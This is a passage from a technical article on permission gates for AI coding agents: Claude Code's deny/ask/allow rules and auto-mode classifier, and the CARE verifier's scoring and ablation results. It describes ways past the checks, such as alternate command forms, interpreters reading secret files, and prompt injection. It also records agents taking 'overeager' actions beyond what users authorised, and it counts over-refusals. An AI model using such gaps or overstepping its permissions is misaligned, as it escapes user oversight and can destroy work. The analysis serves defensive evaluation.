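| Types | The model sends a list where text belongs | The regular expressions, which raise an error when given a list |
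| Length limits | The pattern is empty or enormous | The expression refuses an empty pattern; only the time limit restrains a search for an enormous one |
| Regular expressions | A line break in the pattern makes every line match | None against the line break; the array, marker and containment test still stop shell injection, added options and outside folders |
| Containment test | The folder lies outside the project | The expression refuses full paths, but parent references and links get through |
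| Fixed program and options | The model chooses another program or a harmful option | None |
| Argument array, replaced by a shell string | A space in the pattern adds another place to search, which the containment test never sees | The expression refuses characters that could start a second command; the marker stops the extra words from becoming options |
| Option-ending marker | A pattern that begins with a hyphen becomes an option | None for the pattern; the full path still protects the folder |

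## Permission rules in Claude Code

The file-search tool is easy to check because it does only one thing. A coding agent also has to build, test and commit code, and its developers cannot write a separate tool for every program a project might use. Claude Code therefore gives the model a general Bash tool and checks each command as it arrives. Its command gate combines rules that users write, a built-in list of harmless commands, and a fallback for everything else. The fallback was a person in early versions, but by late 2026 it was a second model by default.

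The host program, Claude Code, enforces the permission rules. According to Anthropic's permissions documentation, instructions in a prompt or in a project's notes for the model affect what the model tries to do, but not what Claude Code allows. So if planted text misleads the model, the same rules still apply.

### Deny, then ask, then allow

A rule names a tool and, usually, a pattern in brackets that describes some of its uses. Users keep their rules in a settings file:

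```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "deny":  ["Bash(git push *)"],
    "ask":   ["Bash(git commit *)"],
    "allow": ["Bash(npm test *)"]
  }
}
```

With these rules, Claude Code refuses commands that begin with `git push`, which sends changes to a shared server. It asks the user before it commits changes, and it runs the project's tests without asking.

Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match, even if a later rule is more specific. If a user denies `aws *`, which covers every command of Amazon's cloud tool, an allow rule for the harmless `aws s3 ls` has no effect. To make that exception, the user has to replace the broad denial with several narrower ones. This takes more work, but it means that nobody can cancel a denial by adding an allow rule. The same is true of dk-runner's permanent denials, although dkod's developers, not the user,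 chose those.

The order of the other two lists, ask and allow, also matters. Docker's *Permissions*, which documents that company's own agent, puts allow before ask. Under that order, a rule that allows every Git command also allows pushes, even if another rule requires confirmation for them. Claude Code checks ask rules first, so a user can allow a whole family of commands and still be asked to confirm one that is hard to undo.

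Rules can come from the user, the project or an organisation's administrators, and a deny rule from any of them overrides an allow rule from any other. Claude Code applies a project's allow rules only after the user agrees to trust the folder, because a stranger may have written the repository. It applies the project's deny and ask rules immediately, since these can only restrict the agent. Only a mod, which is an extension the user installs, can approve a call that a deny rule blocks, and it cannot do so if the machine has administrator-managed settings or the session uses a Team or Enterprise login.

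### What a wildcard covers

A rule without an asterisk matches one exact command. An asterisk matches any text, including spaces, so how much a rule covers depends on where the asterisk is. For example, `Bash(git log *)` allows the commands that show a project's history, while `Bash(git *)` allows every Git command, including those that delete work.

A space before the asterisk changes which commands a rule matches. `Bash(ls *)` matches `ls` alone or followed by a space, but `Bash(ls*)` also matches `lsof`, an unrelated program that lists open files. dk-runner avoids this mistake by requiring every prefix to end where a word ends, whereas Claude Code leaves the choice to whoever writes the rule.

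An asterisk in the middle is riskier. In `Bash(git * main)`, the asterisk matches any Git operation and any options before it, including one that makes Git run another program, so the rule allows more than operations on the `main` branch. Claude Code warns the user at startup about allow rules like this. The documentation advises writing out the program and its subcommand, and using the asterisk only for the part that varies.

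### Splitting commands and removing wrappers

dk-runner refuses any command that contains `&&`. Claude Code splits the line at `&&` and at the other operators that separate commands, including pipes, semicolons and line breaks. It runs the line without a prompt only if it can approve every part.

A deny or ask rule applies if any part of a command matches it, including parts inside command substitutions and loops. For example, if a user has an ask rule for `git clean *`, which deletes files that Git does not track, Claude Code asks about `echo "$(git clean -f)"`.

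Some programs exist only to run another command in a particular way. For example, `timeout 30 npm test` runs the tests and stops them after thirty seconds. Claude Code strips certain wrappers like this before it compares a command with the rules, so `Bash(npm test *)` also covers `timeout 30 npm test`. This is canonicalisation, like ZeptoClaw's treatment of Git's general options. The list of wrappers is built in, and users cannot extend it.

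In Claude Code, a wildcard rule cannot approve `watch`, which repeats a command, or `flock`, which runs one while holding a lock. In Manual mode, where a person decides, Claude Code always asks before running them unless the user has written a rule for the exact command. Tools such as `npx` and `docker exec` get no special handling, so a rule that allows `docker exec *` allows any program to run inside the container. Anthropic recommends a separate rule for each inner command.

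A command can begin by setting an environment variable, as in `NODE_ENV=test npm test`. An allow rule still matches such a command only if the variable is one of the few Anthropic considers safe, while a deny rule matches regardless of the variable.

Claude Code checks redirections separately from commands. An allow rule for `git commit *` covers the command but not a file that receives its output. Claude Code checks that file against the rules for editing files, as if the model had asked to write it directly. This solves the earlier problem with `ls` and `>` in the request for a list of tests.

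### The read-only set and its exceptions

Claude Code treats a built-in set of commands as read-only and runs them without asking, so that users don't have to approve each command when an agent explores a project by listing folders and reading files. The set includes `ls`, `cat`, `grep`, `find`, `wc`, `diff`, `cd` and the read-only forms of `git`. Users cannot edit the set, but they can write an ask or deny rule for any command in it.

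Most of the exceptions exist because several of these programs are harmless only with some of their options. `find` lists files, but it can also delete them or start another program, so Claude Code does not count those uses as read-only. File-name patterns add a further risk, because a matching file name may begin with a hyphen and cause argument injection. Claude Code runs `ls *.ts` without asking because every option of `ls` is read-only, but it asks for permission before running `find`, `sort`, `sed` or `git` with an unquoted pattern. The file-search tool prevents argument injection with its `--` marker. A gate for general commands receives them already written and cannot add the marker, so it asks instead.

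Other exceptions apply to combinations of operations. Running `cd` into a project folder and running `git status` are each harmless alone, but a folder can contain hooks, which are scripts that Git runs automatically. Claude Code therefore asks when a command moves to a different folder and then runs Git there. It also asks about a `cd` followed by a redirection if it cannot work out which folder the output file will end up in. The earlier request to save a list of tests would probably trigger a prompt for this reason, since its `cd` depends on the value of `$PROJECT`.

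Claude Code needs these exceptions because it allows options and metacharacters that dk-runner bans outright. Each exception relies on code that handles some detail of the shell or of a program, and that code can be wrong. CVE's *Claude Code Command Validation Bypass Allows Arbitrary Code Execution* (2025), an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, reports that errors in parsing shell commands let harmful commands pass the read-only check and run arbitrary code, and that version 1.0.93 fixed the fault.

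### Commands that Claude Code cannot parse

If Claude Code cannot fully parse a command, it does not treat the command as read-only, and in Manual mode it asks the user for approval. Commands longer than 10,000 characters always prompt because they are too long for the analysis. An allow rule for part of such a command does not remove the prompt. Claude Code also cannot fully parse a line that ends in `&&`, so it does not split the line, and an allow rule for the first part has no effect.

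Asking the user guards against parse divergence because it prevents Claude Code from approving the command by mistake. It is weaker than refusing, because the user can still make that mistake. The user has to make sense of a command that a program built for the purpose could not analyse, in the middle of other work, and few people will read 10,000 characters of shell text closely.

### A two-part command in Manual mode

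Suppose the model has changed some code and requests `git status && npm test`, which lists the changed files and then runs the tests. The user has the settings shown earlier and works in Manual mode.

1. Claude Code parses the line and splits it at `&&` into `git status` and `npm test`. Neither part has a wrapper to remove.
2. It compares both parts with the deny rule for `git push *`. Neither matches.
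3. It compares both with the ask rule for `git commit *`. Neither matches.
4. It looks for a reason to approve each part. No allow rule covers `git status`, but the command is in the read-only set. `npm test` matches the allow rule, because a final asterisk after a space also matches the command with nothing after it.
5. Both parts have approval, so the line runs without a prompt.

Small changes to the rules or to the request alter the outcome:

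| Change | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The user removes the allow rule | Prompt | Nothing decides `npm test` |
| The allow rule is `Bash(git *)` instead | Prompt | It covers only the first part |
| The user adds an ask rule for `npm *` | Prompt | Ask rules come before allow rules |
| The user adds a deny rule for `npm *` | Refusal of the whole line | One denied part is enough |
| The model writes `timeout 30 npm test` | Runs | Claude Code removes the wrapper |
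| The model adds `> results.txt` | Depends on the rules for editing files | The allow rule does not cover the output file |

If no rule allows `npm test`, Claude Code prompts the user before running a line that contains `git status` followed by `npm test`, and the user can choose to approve `npm test` permanently. Claude Code then saves a rule for `npm test` alone, because `git status` never needed approval. The saved rule still covers `npm test` when a different command comes before it, and it applies to later sessions anywhere in the same repository.

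None of the five steps examines what `npm test` will do, so Claude Code has the same weakness here as dk-runner has with `pytest`. The rule also stays in force when somebody changes the test script. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, which is meant to delete old build files and recompile the program. The cleaning step deletes only the build folder in one project, but deletes the source code and the repository's history in another. No rule about the command's text can distinguish the two cases, because the text is the same in both.

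### What a rule does not guarantee

Claude Code splits the line and removes the wrappers before comparing the text with a deny rule. The same program can often be started in another form that the rule does not match. Anthropic says that a deny or ask rule covers the form Claude usually writes and "isn't a security boundary around the program".

A deny rule will stop most mistaken pushes, because the model will probably write them in the ordinary way, but it protects much less against prompt injection. A user can get a firmer guarantee by denying the entire Bash tool, which removes it from the model's list of tools, but the agent then cannot run any commands through it.

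Rules about arguments are weaker still. For example, a rule written to limit downloads to GitHub, `Bash(curl http://github.com/ *)`, misses the same address with `https`, an option placed before the address, a short link that redirects to GitHub, and an address held in a variable. In an allow rule these gaps only produce extra prompts, but in a deny rule they let through requests that the user meant to stop. Anthropic suggests denying the download programs and giving the model a separate web-fetching tool with a list of permitted domains. However, Bash can still reach other domains through any other program that can open a network connection.

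File rules also cover only some ways of accessing a file. If a user adds a rule that denies reads of `.env`, a file that often holds passwords, Claude Code applies it to its own file tools and to shell commands it recognises, such as `cat`, but not to a Python script that opens the file itself. Anthropic refers users to the sandbox for limits that don't depend on a command's text.

Users can also supply a hook, a program that inspects each request before it runs. A hook can block a command that an allow rule would permit, but its approval does not override a deny or ask rule. It can apply a more careful test than a wildcard, such as parsing a web address, but most hooks will still read only the command's text.

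### Allowlists against denylists

Allowlists and denylists both have gaps, but ordinary use helps users fix only those in the allowlist. When an allowlist omits a harmless command, the user gets an unnecessary prompt and can add a rule. A harmful command missing from a denylist has no effect until the model requests it, so ordinary work doesn't reveal the gap.

Denylists are also much harder to complete, because a computer usually offers many ways to do the same thing. In *One Goal, Many Commands*, Chen and Lin (2026) studied 1,709 denylists that developers had published for AI agents. They found that 69.0 to 98.6% had gaps, and that completing one would take 217 more commands on average. Few people would write a list that long, and new software would soon make it incomplete again.

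Claude Code's designers seem to have had this difference in mind, because the matching rules make commands harder to approve and easier to refuse. An allow rule has to account for every part of a joined command, while a deny rule needs to match only one part. If a path goes through a symbolic link, an allow rule must match both the link and the file it leads to, while a deny rule needs to match only one of them. An allow rule for `src/**` covers only the folder of that name at the top of the project, but a deny rule for `secrets/**` covers folders of that name at any depth.

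None of this helps if the allow rules are too broad. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow rule for Bash. It also reports that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python, which amount to nearly the same thing because an interpreter will run any code it receives. People write such rules to avoid prompts, but the rules let almost every command through. That leaves deny rules as the main protection, the role they are least suited to.

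A sensible set of rules has short, specific allow entries for the commands a project uses every day. Deny rules are worth having for a few serious mistakes, such as pushing to the shared server, because they don't interfere with ordinary work and no allow rule can override them. However, they may not stop someone who is trying to get around them.

### Where undecided commands go

Claude Code's permission mode determines what happens to the many commands that match no rule and are not in the read-only set. In Manual mode, these commands need approval, which Anthropic describes as "fail-closed matching".

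| Mode | What happens to an undecided shell command |
|---|---|
| Manual | Claude Code asks the user |
| Accept edits | Common file commands such as `mkdir`, `mv` and `rm` run inside the project; Claude Code asks about the rest |
| Plan | The classifier reviews it if auto mode is available; otherwise Claude Code asks |
| Auto | The classifier, a separate model, approves or blocks it |
| Don't ask | Claude Code refuses it |
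| Bypass permissions | It runs, apart from a few actions that no mode approves automatically |

Deny rules apply in all six modes. "Don't ask" mode is the strictest for commands that the rules don't decide. It makes the allow rules a true allowlist, which suits automated jobs with nobody present to answer a prompt. Bypass mode is the least strict, and Anthropic recommends it only inside a container or virtual machine where the agent cannot do damage. Even so, a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, according to Anthropic's figures from the summer of 2026.

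Since version 2.1.283, interactive sessions in a terminal or in the VS Code editor start in auto mode unless the user or an administrator has chosen otherwise. According to Anthropic's documentation on permission modes, Claude Code applies the user's rules first, then approves read-only actions and most edits inside the project, and sends nearly everything else to the classifier. On entering auto mode, it sets aside allow rules that would permit arbitrary code, including those for every Bash command and for interpreters. Otherwise, the commands that could do the most harm would never reach the classifier. A narrow rule such as `Bash(npm test)` stays in effect, so `npm test` would run without going to the classifier.

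When the classifier blocks a command, the model receives a reason and can try something else. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In an automated run with nobody to ask, the action stays blocked and the model continues. If the classifier returns no usable verdict, Claude Code blocks the action.

### What the 93% approval rate measures

The argument for replacing human approval is based on how people respond to permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these prompts, and describes approval fatigue, in which people who see many prompts stop paying close attention.

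The 93% is the share of all permission prompts that users approve, not the share of dangerous commands they let through. On its own, it does not prove that anyone is careless, because a perfectly attentive user would approve 93% of requests if 93% were harmless. In August 2026 Anthropic gave a newer figure of 97% and reported that users reject 39% of the plans the model presents for approval. Users evidently read some requests and object to them, but a plan leaves more room for disagreement than a test command does, so the comparison is only suggestive.

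An experiment in the same publication provides better evidence. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study. Once in each session, the experimenters replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts, consistent with approval fatigue. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

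The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose from a bad command, so the 13.6% probably understates how careful people are with their own files. Anthropic also published the study to support a change to its product. But the gap is very large, and low stakes alone don't easily explain the decline over a session.

Requiring a person to approve every command the classifier allowed would have added very little protection in this test. Auto mode allowed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers refused six of those, about 5%. If the two kinds of review had failed independently, the testers would have refused about 16. Someone who saw only a few prompts a day might do better, because they would be more likely to consider each one carefully.

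### What the 17% miss rate measures

The classifier's best-known error rate comes from a much smaller set of commands. Anthropic collected 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the model was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorised, for example by deleting something it judged to be in the way. Employees had refused these actions at the time, or someone had flagged them afterwards. The complete classifier let through 17% of them, or about nine.

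The 17% figure is a false-negative rate, the share of harmful actions that a check allows. It does not mean that 17% of the actions auto mode allows are harmful, since overeager actions are a small part of ordinary work. It also does not measure resistance to prompt injection. The estimate is rough because it is based on only 52 cases. If they were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

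The design of the classifier explains part of the result. It works in two stages. A quick filter answers yes or no and leans towards blocking, and only the actions it flags go to a slower stage that reasons about them. Anthropic tested both on the 52 overeager actions, on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its employees, and on 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out:

| | Harmless calls blocked | Overeager actions missed | Artificial data leaks missed |
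|---|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage makes the classifier less safe but far more usable. It reviews only commands the filter has flagged, so it can only release them, whereas another test in dk-runner could only make the validator stricter. The second stage reduces the false-positive rate to about a twentieth of the filter's, but more than doubles the share of overeager actions that get through. The filter alone would block one harmless call in twelve, which would repeatedly interrupt a long task, and users might well respond by switching to bypass mode. The CARE verifier reduces model calls differently, by sending only borderline commands to a model.

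In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. For example, a user might ask the agent to clean up a pull request (a proposed set of changes), and the classifier might treat that general request as permission to overwrite the shared history. Wildcard rules apply regardless of consent, so an ask rule for that command would catch the mistake.

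The classifier receives the user's messages and the model's tool calls. Anthropic deliberately leaves out the model's explanations and, in requests from Claude Code, the results of earlier commands. Text planted in a file therefore cannot reach the classifier directly, and the model's explanations cannot influence its decision. But the classifier cannot always determine where a value came from, such as the number of a job the model is trying to cancel.

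The 17% figure comes from a version that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The default classifier now runs on Sonnet 5, and Anthropic has made other changes. In tests with artificial attacks by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic reports those results separately from the results for overeager actions, and the two test sets differ too much to show whether the 17% has improved.

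In a separate test commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs made 720 prompt injection attempts against three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. This is weak evidence of the classifier's effectiveness, because even in bypass mode, without the additional safeguards, the attacks succeeded against the latest Claude models only 0.09% of the time on average.

Like the rules, a classifier that reads requests and commands can miss harm in a script that a command starts. Wu and colleagues propose first running each command in a temporary copy of the workspace, without network access, and giving a model a report of the effects. The system then keeps or undoes the changes. The researchers tested this method on 102 tasks with harmful behaviour hidden inside a project's own tools. With their method, harm occurred in 7.8% of the tasks, compared with at least 35.3% under the six existing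 systems they tried. It blocked only 1.0% of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless.

The researchers built these tasks around the weakness their method addresses, so its advantage would be smaller on a more ordinary mix of commands. Their comparison with auto mode also used a different classifier model from Anthropic's, so it does not measure the version Claude Code users have. But the low rate of false blocks is still an advantage over text checks, which cannot distinguish the harmful tasks from the harmless ones.

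## What each layer adds in the CARE verifier

dk-runner and ZeptoClaw apply several text checks in a row, but their developers' tests do not show how many harmful commands each check catches. The researchers who described CARE, another command gate, in July 2026 did measure this. CARE (short for Canonicalization, Attribution, and Resolution Engine) scores a command on four kinds of evidence, adds the scores together and sends borderline cases to a language model. The researchers removed one kind of evidence at a time and counted how many dangerous commands then got through.

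### How CARE scores a command

CARE begins with canonicalisation. Assembling a program's name from variables, encoding it, or wrapping it in a second shell can obscure what a command does. CARE undoes the common forms of obfuscation so the later steps can check something close to what the shell will run. ZeptoClaw and Claude Code do this too, but for a narrower range of cases.

CARE then parses the command into a syntax tree, which records how its parts fit together, and gives the command a syntax score between 0 and 1. A pipe that feeds text into an interpreter scores 1.00 and an ordinary pipe scores 0.05, whereas dk-runner rejects both.

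CARE is supposed to fail closed if the parser fails and the text contains a high-risk word, but one side test casts some doubt on this. The parser failed on 11% of 65 dangerous Bash commands, and the researchers say CARE refuses such commands by default. Yet they report a detection rate of 89% for the same set, which is what one would expect if the unparsed commands had passed.

In the third step, CARE checks the command's meaning by looking up the program in a list of about 250 and assigning it to one of nine risk classes. Programs that read data, such as `ls` and `grep`, score 0, local copying and moving 0.15, network transfers 0.40, changes to permissions 0.75, and wiping a disk 1.00. A program missing from the list scores 0.35. Extra code examines the options passed to programs such as `find`.

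CARE next scores path sensitivity, which depends on whether the command reads or writes. Reading an ordinary file in `/etc`, the folder for system settings, scores 0.10, and writing to it scores 0.70. Private keys score at least 0.85 either way. Files in the project score 0. If a command names several paths, CARE uses the highest score.

The last kind of evidence is a match with a known risk pattern. CARE has 139 patterns, of which 92 come from ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attackers' techniques; 31 come from GTFOBins, a catalogue of ordinary Unix programs that attackers can misuse; and 16 were written by the researchers. CARE multiplies each pattern's confidence value by 1.00, 0.85 or 0.60, depending on the pattern's source, and again uses the highest result.

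CARE combines the four scores like this:

`score = 0.3 × meaning + 0.3 × path + 0.3 × pattern + 0.1 × syntax`

CARE allows a command if its total is below 0.15 and refuses it if the total is 0.35 or more. A total in between produces a warning. CARE refuses the command at once if the warning rests on a strong match with a catalogue pattern, on a high meaning score in a high-risk class, or on a sensitive path, such as when the command writes to a system file. Only the remaining warnings go to the model judge. The judge receives the command, its score and the evidence, and is instructed to refuse when in doubt. Unlike the auto mode classifier, it does not receive the user's request.

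### Three copies

The next table shows three ways of copying files, with CARE's default weights. The layer scores for the first two commands are illustrative and were read by hand from CARE's published tables. The scores for the third come from a trace the researchers published.

| Layer | Weight | `cp notes.txt backup.txt` | `cp notes.txt /etc/hosts` | `rsync` of a build folder to another server |
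|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Path | 0.3 | 0 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Pattern | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Syntax | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 0.045 | 0.42 | 0.345 |
| Result | | Allowed | Refused | Warning, then allowed by the judge |

The first command copies a file within the project. The second uses the same program to overwrite a system file that matches network names to addresses. A list of permitted programs would treat the two alike. Suppose CARE's meaning layer also treated them alike and gave the second command 0.15. The total would fall to 0.255, which corresponds to a warning, but CARE would still refuse the command because it writes to a system file.

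A refusal needs evidence from at least two layers, because each layer can contribute at most 0.30, which is not enough to exceed the upper threshold. Any of the three main layers can trigger a warning alone by scoring 0.5 or more, but the syntax layer cannot do so at any score.

### The main test

The researchers tested CARE on 220 dangerous and 329 safe commands. Most of the dangerous ones came from Atomic Red Team, a library of small tests that imitate attackers' techniques, and from RedCode-Exec, a benchmark of risky code for AI agents. Nearly all the safe ones came from NL2Bash, a collection of Bash commands paired with English descriptions. The researchers tuned CARE on 1,313 other commands and kept close variants of a command together in either the tuning set or the test set.

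CARE detected 167 of the 220 dangerous commands (75.91%) and blocked three safe ones (0.91%). The paper also tests a static profile, which omits the judge and refuses every command that gets a warning.

| Checker | Dangerous commands caught (of 220) | Safe commands blocked (of 329) | Mean time per command |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 regular expressions | 38 | 0 | 0.01 ms |
| OpenClaw4Layer, a four-layer rule checker | 126 | 1 | 0.02 ms |
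| A language model judging every command | 148 | 37 | 45.90 ms |
| Granite Guardian, IBM's safety classifier | 181 | 151 | 17.25 ms |
| CARE, static profile | 167 | 6 | 0.34 ms |
| CARE with the judge | 167 | 3 | 2.32 ms |

The regular expressions caught only 17.27% of the dangerous commands, although they blocked no safe commands. ZeptoClaw's denylist is a similar kind of check, so the result supports its developers' decision not to treat the denylist as the main protection. The result does not measure ZeptoClaw's own patterns, which are different and may do better.

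Some of the other comparisons are less fair. Granite Guardian's developers built it to classify text such as chat messages, and the CARE researchers wrote their own version of OpenClaw4Layer from a published description. CARE may also have had an advantage on the dangerous commands, because Atomic Red Team labels its tests with ATT&CK techniques and two thirds of CARE's patterns come from ATT&CK. The researchers tried to limit this overlap but accept that some may remain.

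Three false positives are also too few to estimate the false positive rate precisely. If the 329 safe commands were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.3% to 2.6%.

### Removing one layer at a time

The researchers then switched off each layer of the static profile in turn, a procedure called ablation.

| Layer removed | Detection rate | Dangerous commands caught | Fewer than with all layers | Safe commands blocked |
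|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.91% | 167 | | 6 |
| Meaning | 42.27% | 93 | 74 | 6 |
| Paths | 52.73% | 116 | 51 | 5 |
| Patterns | 60.91% | 134 | 33 | 1 |
| Syntax | 73.18% | 161 | 6 | 6 |

The meaning layer, which identifies what a program does, and the path layer, which checks which files it touches, contributed more to detection than the pattern layer, which matches known attacks. They also caused fewer false positives. Of the six safe commands that CARE wrongly flagged, the pattern layer accounted for five, the path layer for one, and the meaning layer for none. The pattern layer's value depended heavily on the source of its patterns. On this test, CARE caught 17 fewer dangerous commands without the 92 ATT&CK patterns, 15 fewer without the 16 handwritten ones, and one fewer without the 31 GTFOBins patterns, though the researchers found that the GTFOBins patterns mattered more for commands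 taken from GTFOBins itself.

The small drop for syntax is weak evidence that the layer is unimportant, because with a weight of only 0.1 it could hardly have changed many totals, whatever it found. The syntax tree also helps the rest of CARE by separating the parts of pipelines and nested commands so they can be examined.

### Added scores and vetoes

The table does not show how many dangerous commands only one layer detected. It would if CARE worked like dk-runner, where each test has a veto. If removing one of those tests lets 74 more dangerous commands through, the other tests must have passed all 74.

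Because CARE adds its layers' scores, removing either of two layers can let through a command that both scored as risky. Suppose a dangerous command gets 0.4 from the meaning layer, 0.4 from the path layer and nothing from the others. Each score contributes 0.12, so the total is 0.24, and the static profile refuses the command. If either layer were removed, the total would be 0.12, and the command would run. The ablation table would count this command twice, once in the meaning row and once in the path row, although both layers detected a problem. The drops in the table therefore show that CARE needs its layers to reach the threshold, but not that the layers miss different commands, so they do not prove independence.

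They also don't show how the same layers would work as vetoes. Neither would stop this command if each refused at 0.5, but both would at 0.4, so removing one would change nothing. All four layers also depend on the same canonicalisation, so a disguise that it fails to undo could cause errors in several of them at once.

In CARE's static profile, a score of 0.5 from any one of the three main layers is enough to refuse a command, while smaller scores lead to a refusal only in combination. This is a sensible compromise, since strong evidence from one layer should be enough, but refusing commands on a single weak sign would block a lot of ordinary work.

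Web developers have used both designs for years. CRS is a set of rules for firewalls that inspect requests to websites. In its older mode, described in CRS's *Self-Contained Mode*, the first matching rule blocks the request. This mode is quick and easy to understand, but it doesn't record what later rules would have found, and several minor warnings never add up to a refusal. The default mode since version 3.0 adds points for each match and compares the total with a threshold.

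The threshold then determines whether one rule can still block a request by itself. According to CRS's *Anomaly Scoring*, a critical match scores 5 points by default and the threshold for requests is also 5, so one critical match is enough. More than 50 rules cover attacks on databases, and a real attack of that kind can easily score 15 or 20. A rare attack may match only one rule. If an administrator raises the threshold to 7 to reduce false positives, the database attack will still exceed it, but the rare attack will get through. CRS's maintainers therefore advise against raising the threshold except temporarily, while tuning the rules.

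CARE's lower threshold is just as sensitive. When the researchers reduced it from 0.15 to 0.10, the number of dangerous commands detected rose from 167 to 213, but the number of safe commands blocked rose from six to 76. The likely reason is that an unlisted program scores 0.35, which adds 0.105 to the total, just above the lower setting and well below the default. An ordinary network transfer adds 0.12, which also falls between the two settings. The change therefore turns part of CARE into an allowlist, which blocks programs because they are unlisted. Doubling the weight of the meaning layer produced the same two counts, 213 and 76.

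Raising the threshold had less to recommend it. At 0.20, CARE caught only 143 dangerous commands and still blocked six safe ones.

Vetoes work best when a failed check is conclusive. In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) tested three checks for mistakes, rather than attacks, in shell commands. The first uses Bash's parser to check the syntax, the second checks that the program exists, and the third looks for each option in the program's help text. The first two caught half of the 7,944 invalid commands without blocking any of the 1,986 valid ones. Adding the option check raised detection to 95.8%, but it also blocked 198 valid commands because help texts are incomplete or hard to parse.

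Althoubi recommends that the first two checks refuse a command and that the option check only issue a warning. Each check's contribution is much clearer here than in CARE, partly because the test contained equal numbers of four kinds of error and each check targeted particular kinds. But a command with valid syntax and real options can still delete the wrong folder. To catch such a command, a gate needs the kind of evidence that CARE adds up, in which no single sign is conclusive.

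### What the judge contributes

In the main test, 117 commands received a warning. CARE's own rules refused 94 of them without consulting the judge. The judge refused 20 of the remaining 23 and allowed three, all of them harmless `rsync` transfers like the one in the earlier table. That cut the false positives from six to three. Three corrections are too few to rule out chance (p = 0.25). If the two profiles were equally accurate, a difference at least this large would arise a quarter of the time.

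The judge adds little delay because few commands reach it. With the judge, the median time was 0.24 milliseconds, and 99% of commands took no more than about 50 milliseconds, which is trivial for a coding agent that may wait minutes for a test suite. The tests ran on a server with four powerful graphics processors, and the judge answered with a single word. A larger model that reasons first would take longer. Accuracy is a better argument than delay against sending every command to a model, because the model that judged every command blocked 37 safe ones and caught fewer dangerous ones than CARE.

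Other results suggest that as few dangerous commands as possible should reach the judge. When the researchers switched off the rule that refuses commands with warnings about sensitive paths, 88 commands went to the judge instead of 23. The verifier then caught 154 dangerous commands instead of 167, because the judge released 13 that the rule would have stopped. Removing the rule brought no benefit in return, since the number of safe commands blocked stayed at three.

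The effect was much larger on commands that a model wrote. The researchers gave Qwen3-Coder-30B, an open-weight coding model, prompts with harmful aims and collected 600 of the resulting commands. They ran the commands in containers and counted a harm whenever a command passed the gate and ran successfully. With no gate, 74.83% of the commands counted as harms. The rate was 37.33% with the static profile and 52.50% with the judge, a difference of 91 commands.

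The same Qwen model wrote the commands and served as the judge. The researchers suggest that the judge may have rated its own phrasing harmless, and a judge from another company might do better. The measure is also rough, since a command can run successfully without doing much damage. Even so, the judge saved three safe commands from being blocked in one test and let through 91 harmful ones in another. An agent that reads web pages or strangers' code may encounter prompt injection, so the static profile seems the better choice for it. An agent that works only on trusted files has more use for the judge.

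Both profiles let many of the attacks run. The static profile stopped half of the commands that would have run without a gate. The regular expressions hardly helped, with a rate of 72.67%.

### False positives over repeated turns

An agent may request dozens of commands in one session, so its chance of a mistaken refusal during the session is higher than the false-positive rate for a single command. If each safe command had a 0.91% chance of refusal, independently of the others, an agent would have about a 37% chance of at least one mistaken refusal in fifty safe commands. At the 11.25% rate of the model that judged every command, at least one would be practically certain.

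A refusal doesn't have to end the task, because the model can try another command. The researchers tested this on 300 harmless tasks, such as counting the different browsers in a web server's log. They ran each task once with a single attempt and once with up to five turns.

| Checker | Solved in one attempt | Refusals | Solved in up to five turns | Refusals | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
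| None | 57.33% | 0 | 65.33% | 0 | 1.69 |
| CARE with the judge | 57.00% | 1 | 65.33% | 4 | 1.70 |
| CARE, static profile | 55.67% | 7 | 64.33% | 16 | 1.74 |
| A model judging every command | 50.00% | 44 | 57.67% | 176 | 2.11 |
| Granite Guardian | 36.67% | 131 | 49.33% | 529 | 2.86 |

Over five turns, CARE with the judge did not reduce the number of completed tasks. Out of 300 tasks, the static profile reduced the number completed by three, the model that judged every command by 23, and Granite Guardian by 48.

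The researchers take these figures as a sign that false positives accumulate over repeated turns. Refusals did accumulate, with Granite Guardian's rising from 131 to 529. But the reduction in completed tasks shrank from about 21 percentage points with one attempt to 16 with five turns, because the agent found other ways to finish some of them. For the model that judged every command, the reduction stayed between seven and eight points. The extra turns took more time and more calls to the model.

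Retrying helps less when the task depends on an operation that the checker tends to block. *Agent MechSuits* (2026) reports that 15 of the false positives from AGrail, another checker for agents, involved listing or counting files, and 13 involved deletions that the task had authorised. An agent cannot easily explore a project without listing its files, so a retry will probably meet the same refusal.

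Results from other kinds of agent also link false positives to unfinished work. In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026), an agent that carries out physical tasks completed 61.87% of safe tasks without a checker, 59.20% with a checker that had a false-positive rate of 2.68%, and 45.15% with one that had a rate of 26.76%. The evidence for coding agents is less clear. In *AgentGuard* (2026), Claude Code completed 49% of harmless tasks without a checker and 42% with one, but with only 100 tasks, the true effect could range from a 17-point loss to a 3-point gain. The share of tasks completed without any abnormal behaviour rose from 21.7% to 35.0%, so the checker may well have been worth using despite any lost work.

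### Less familiar commands

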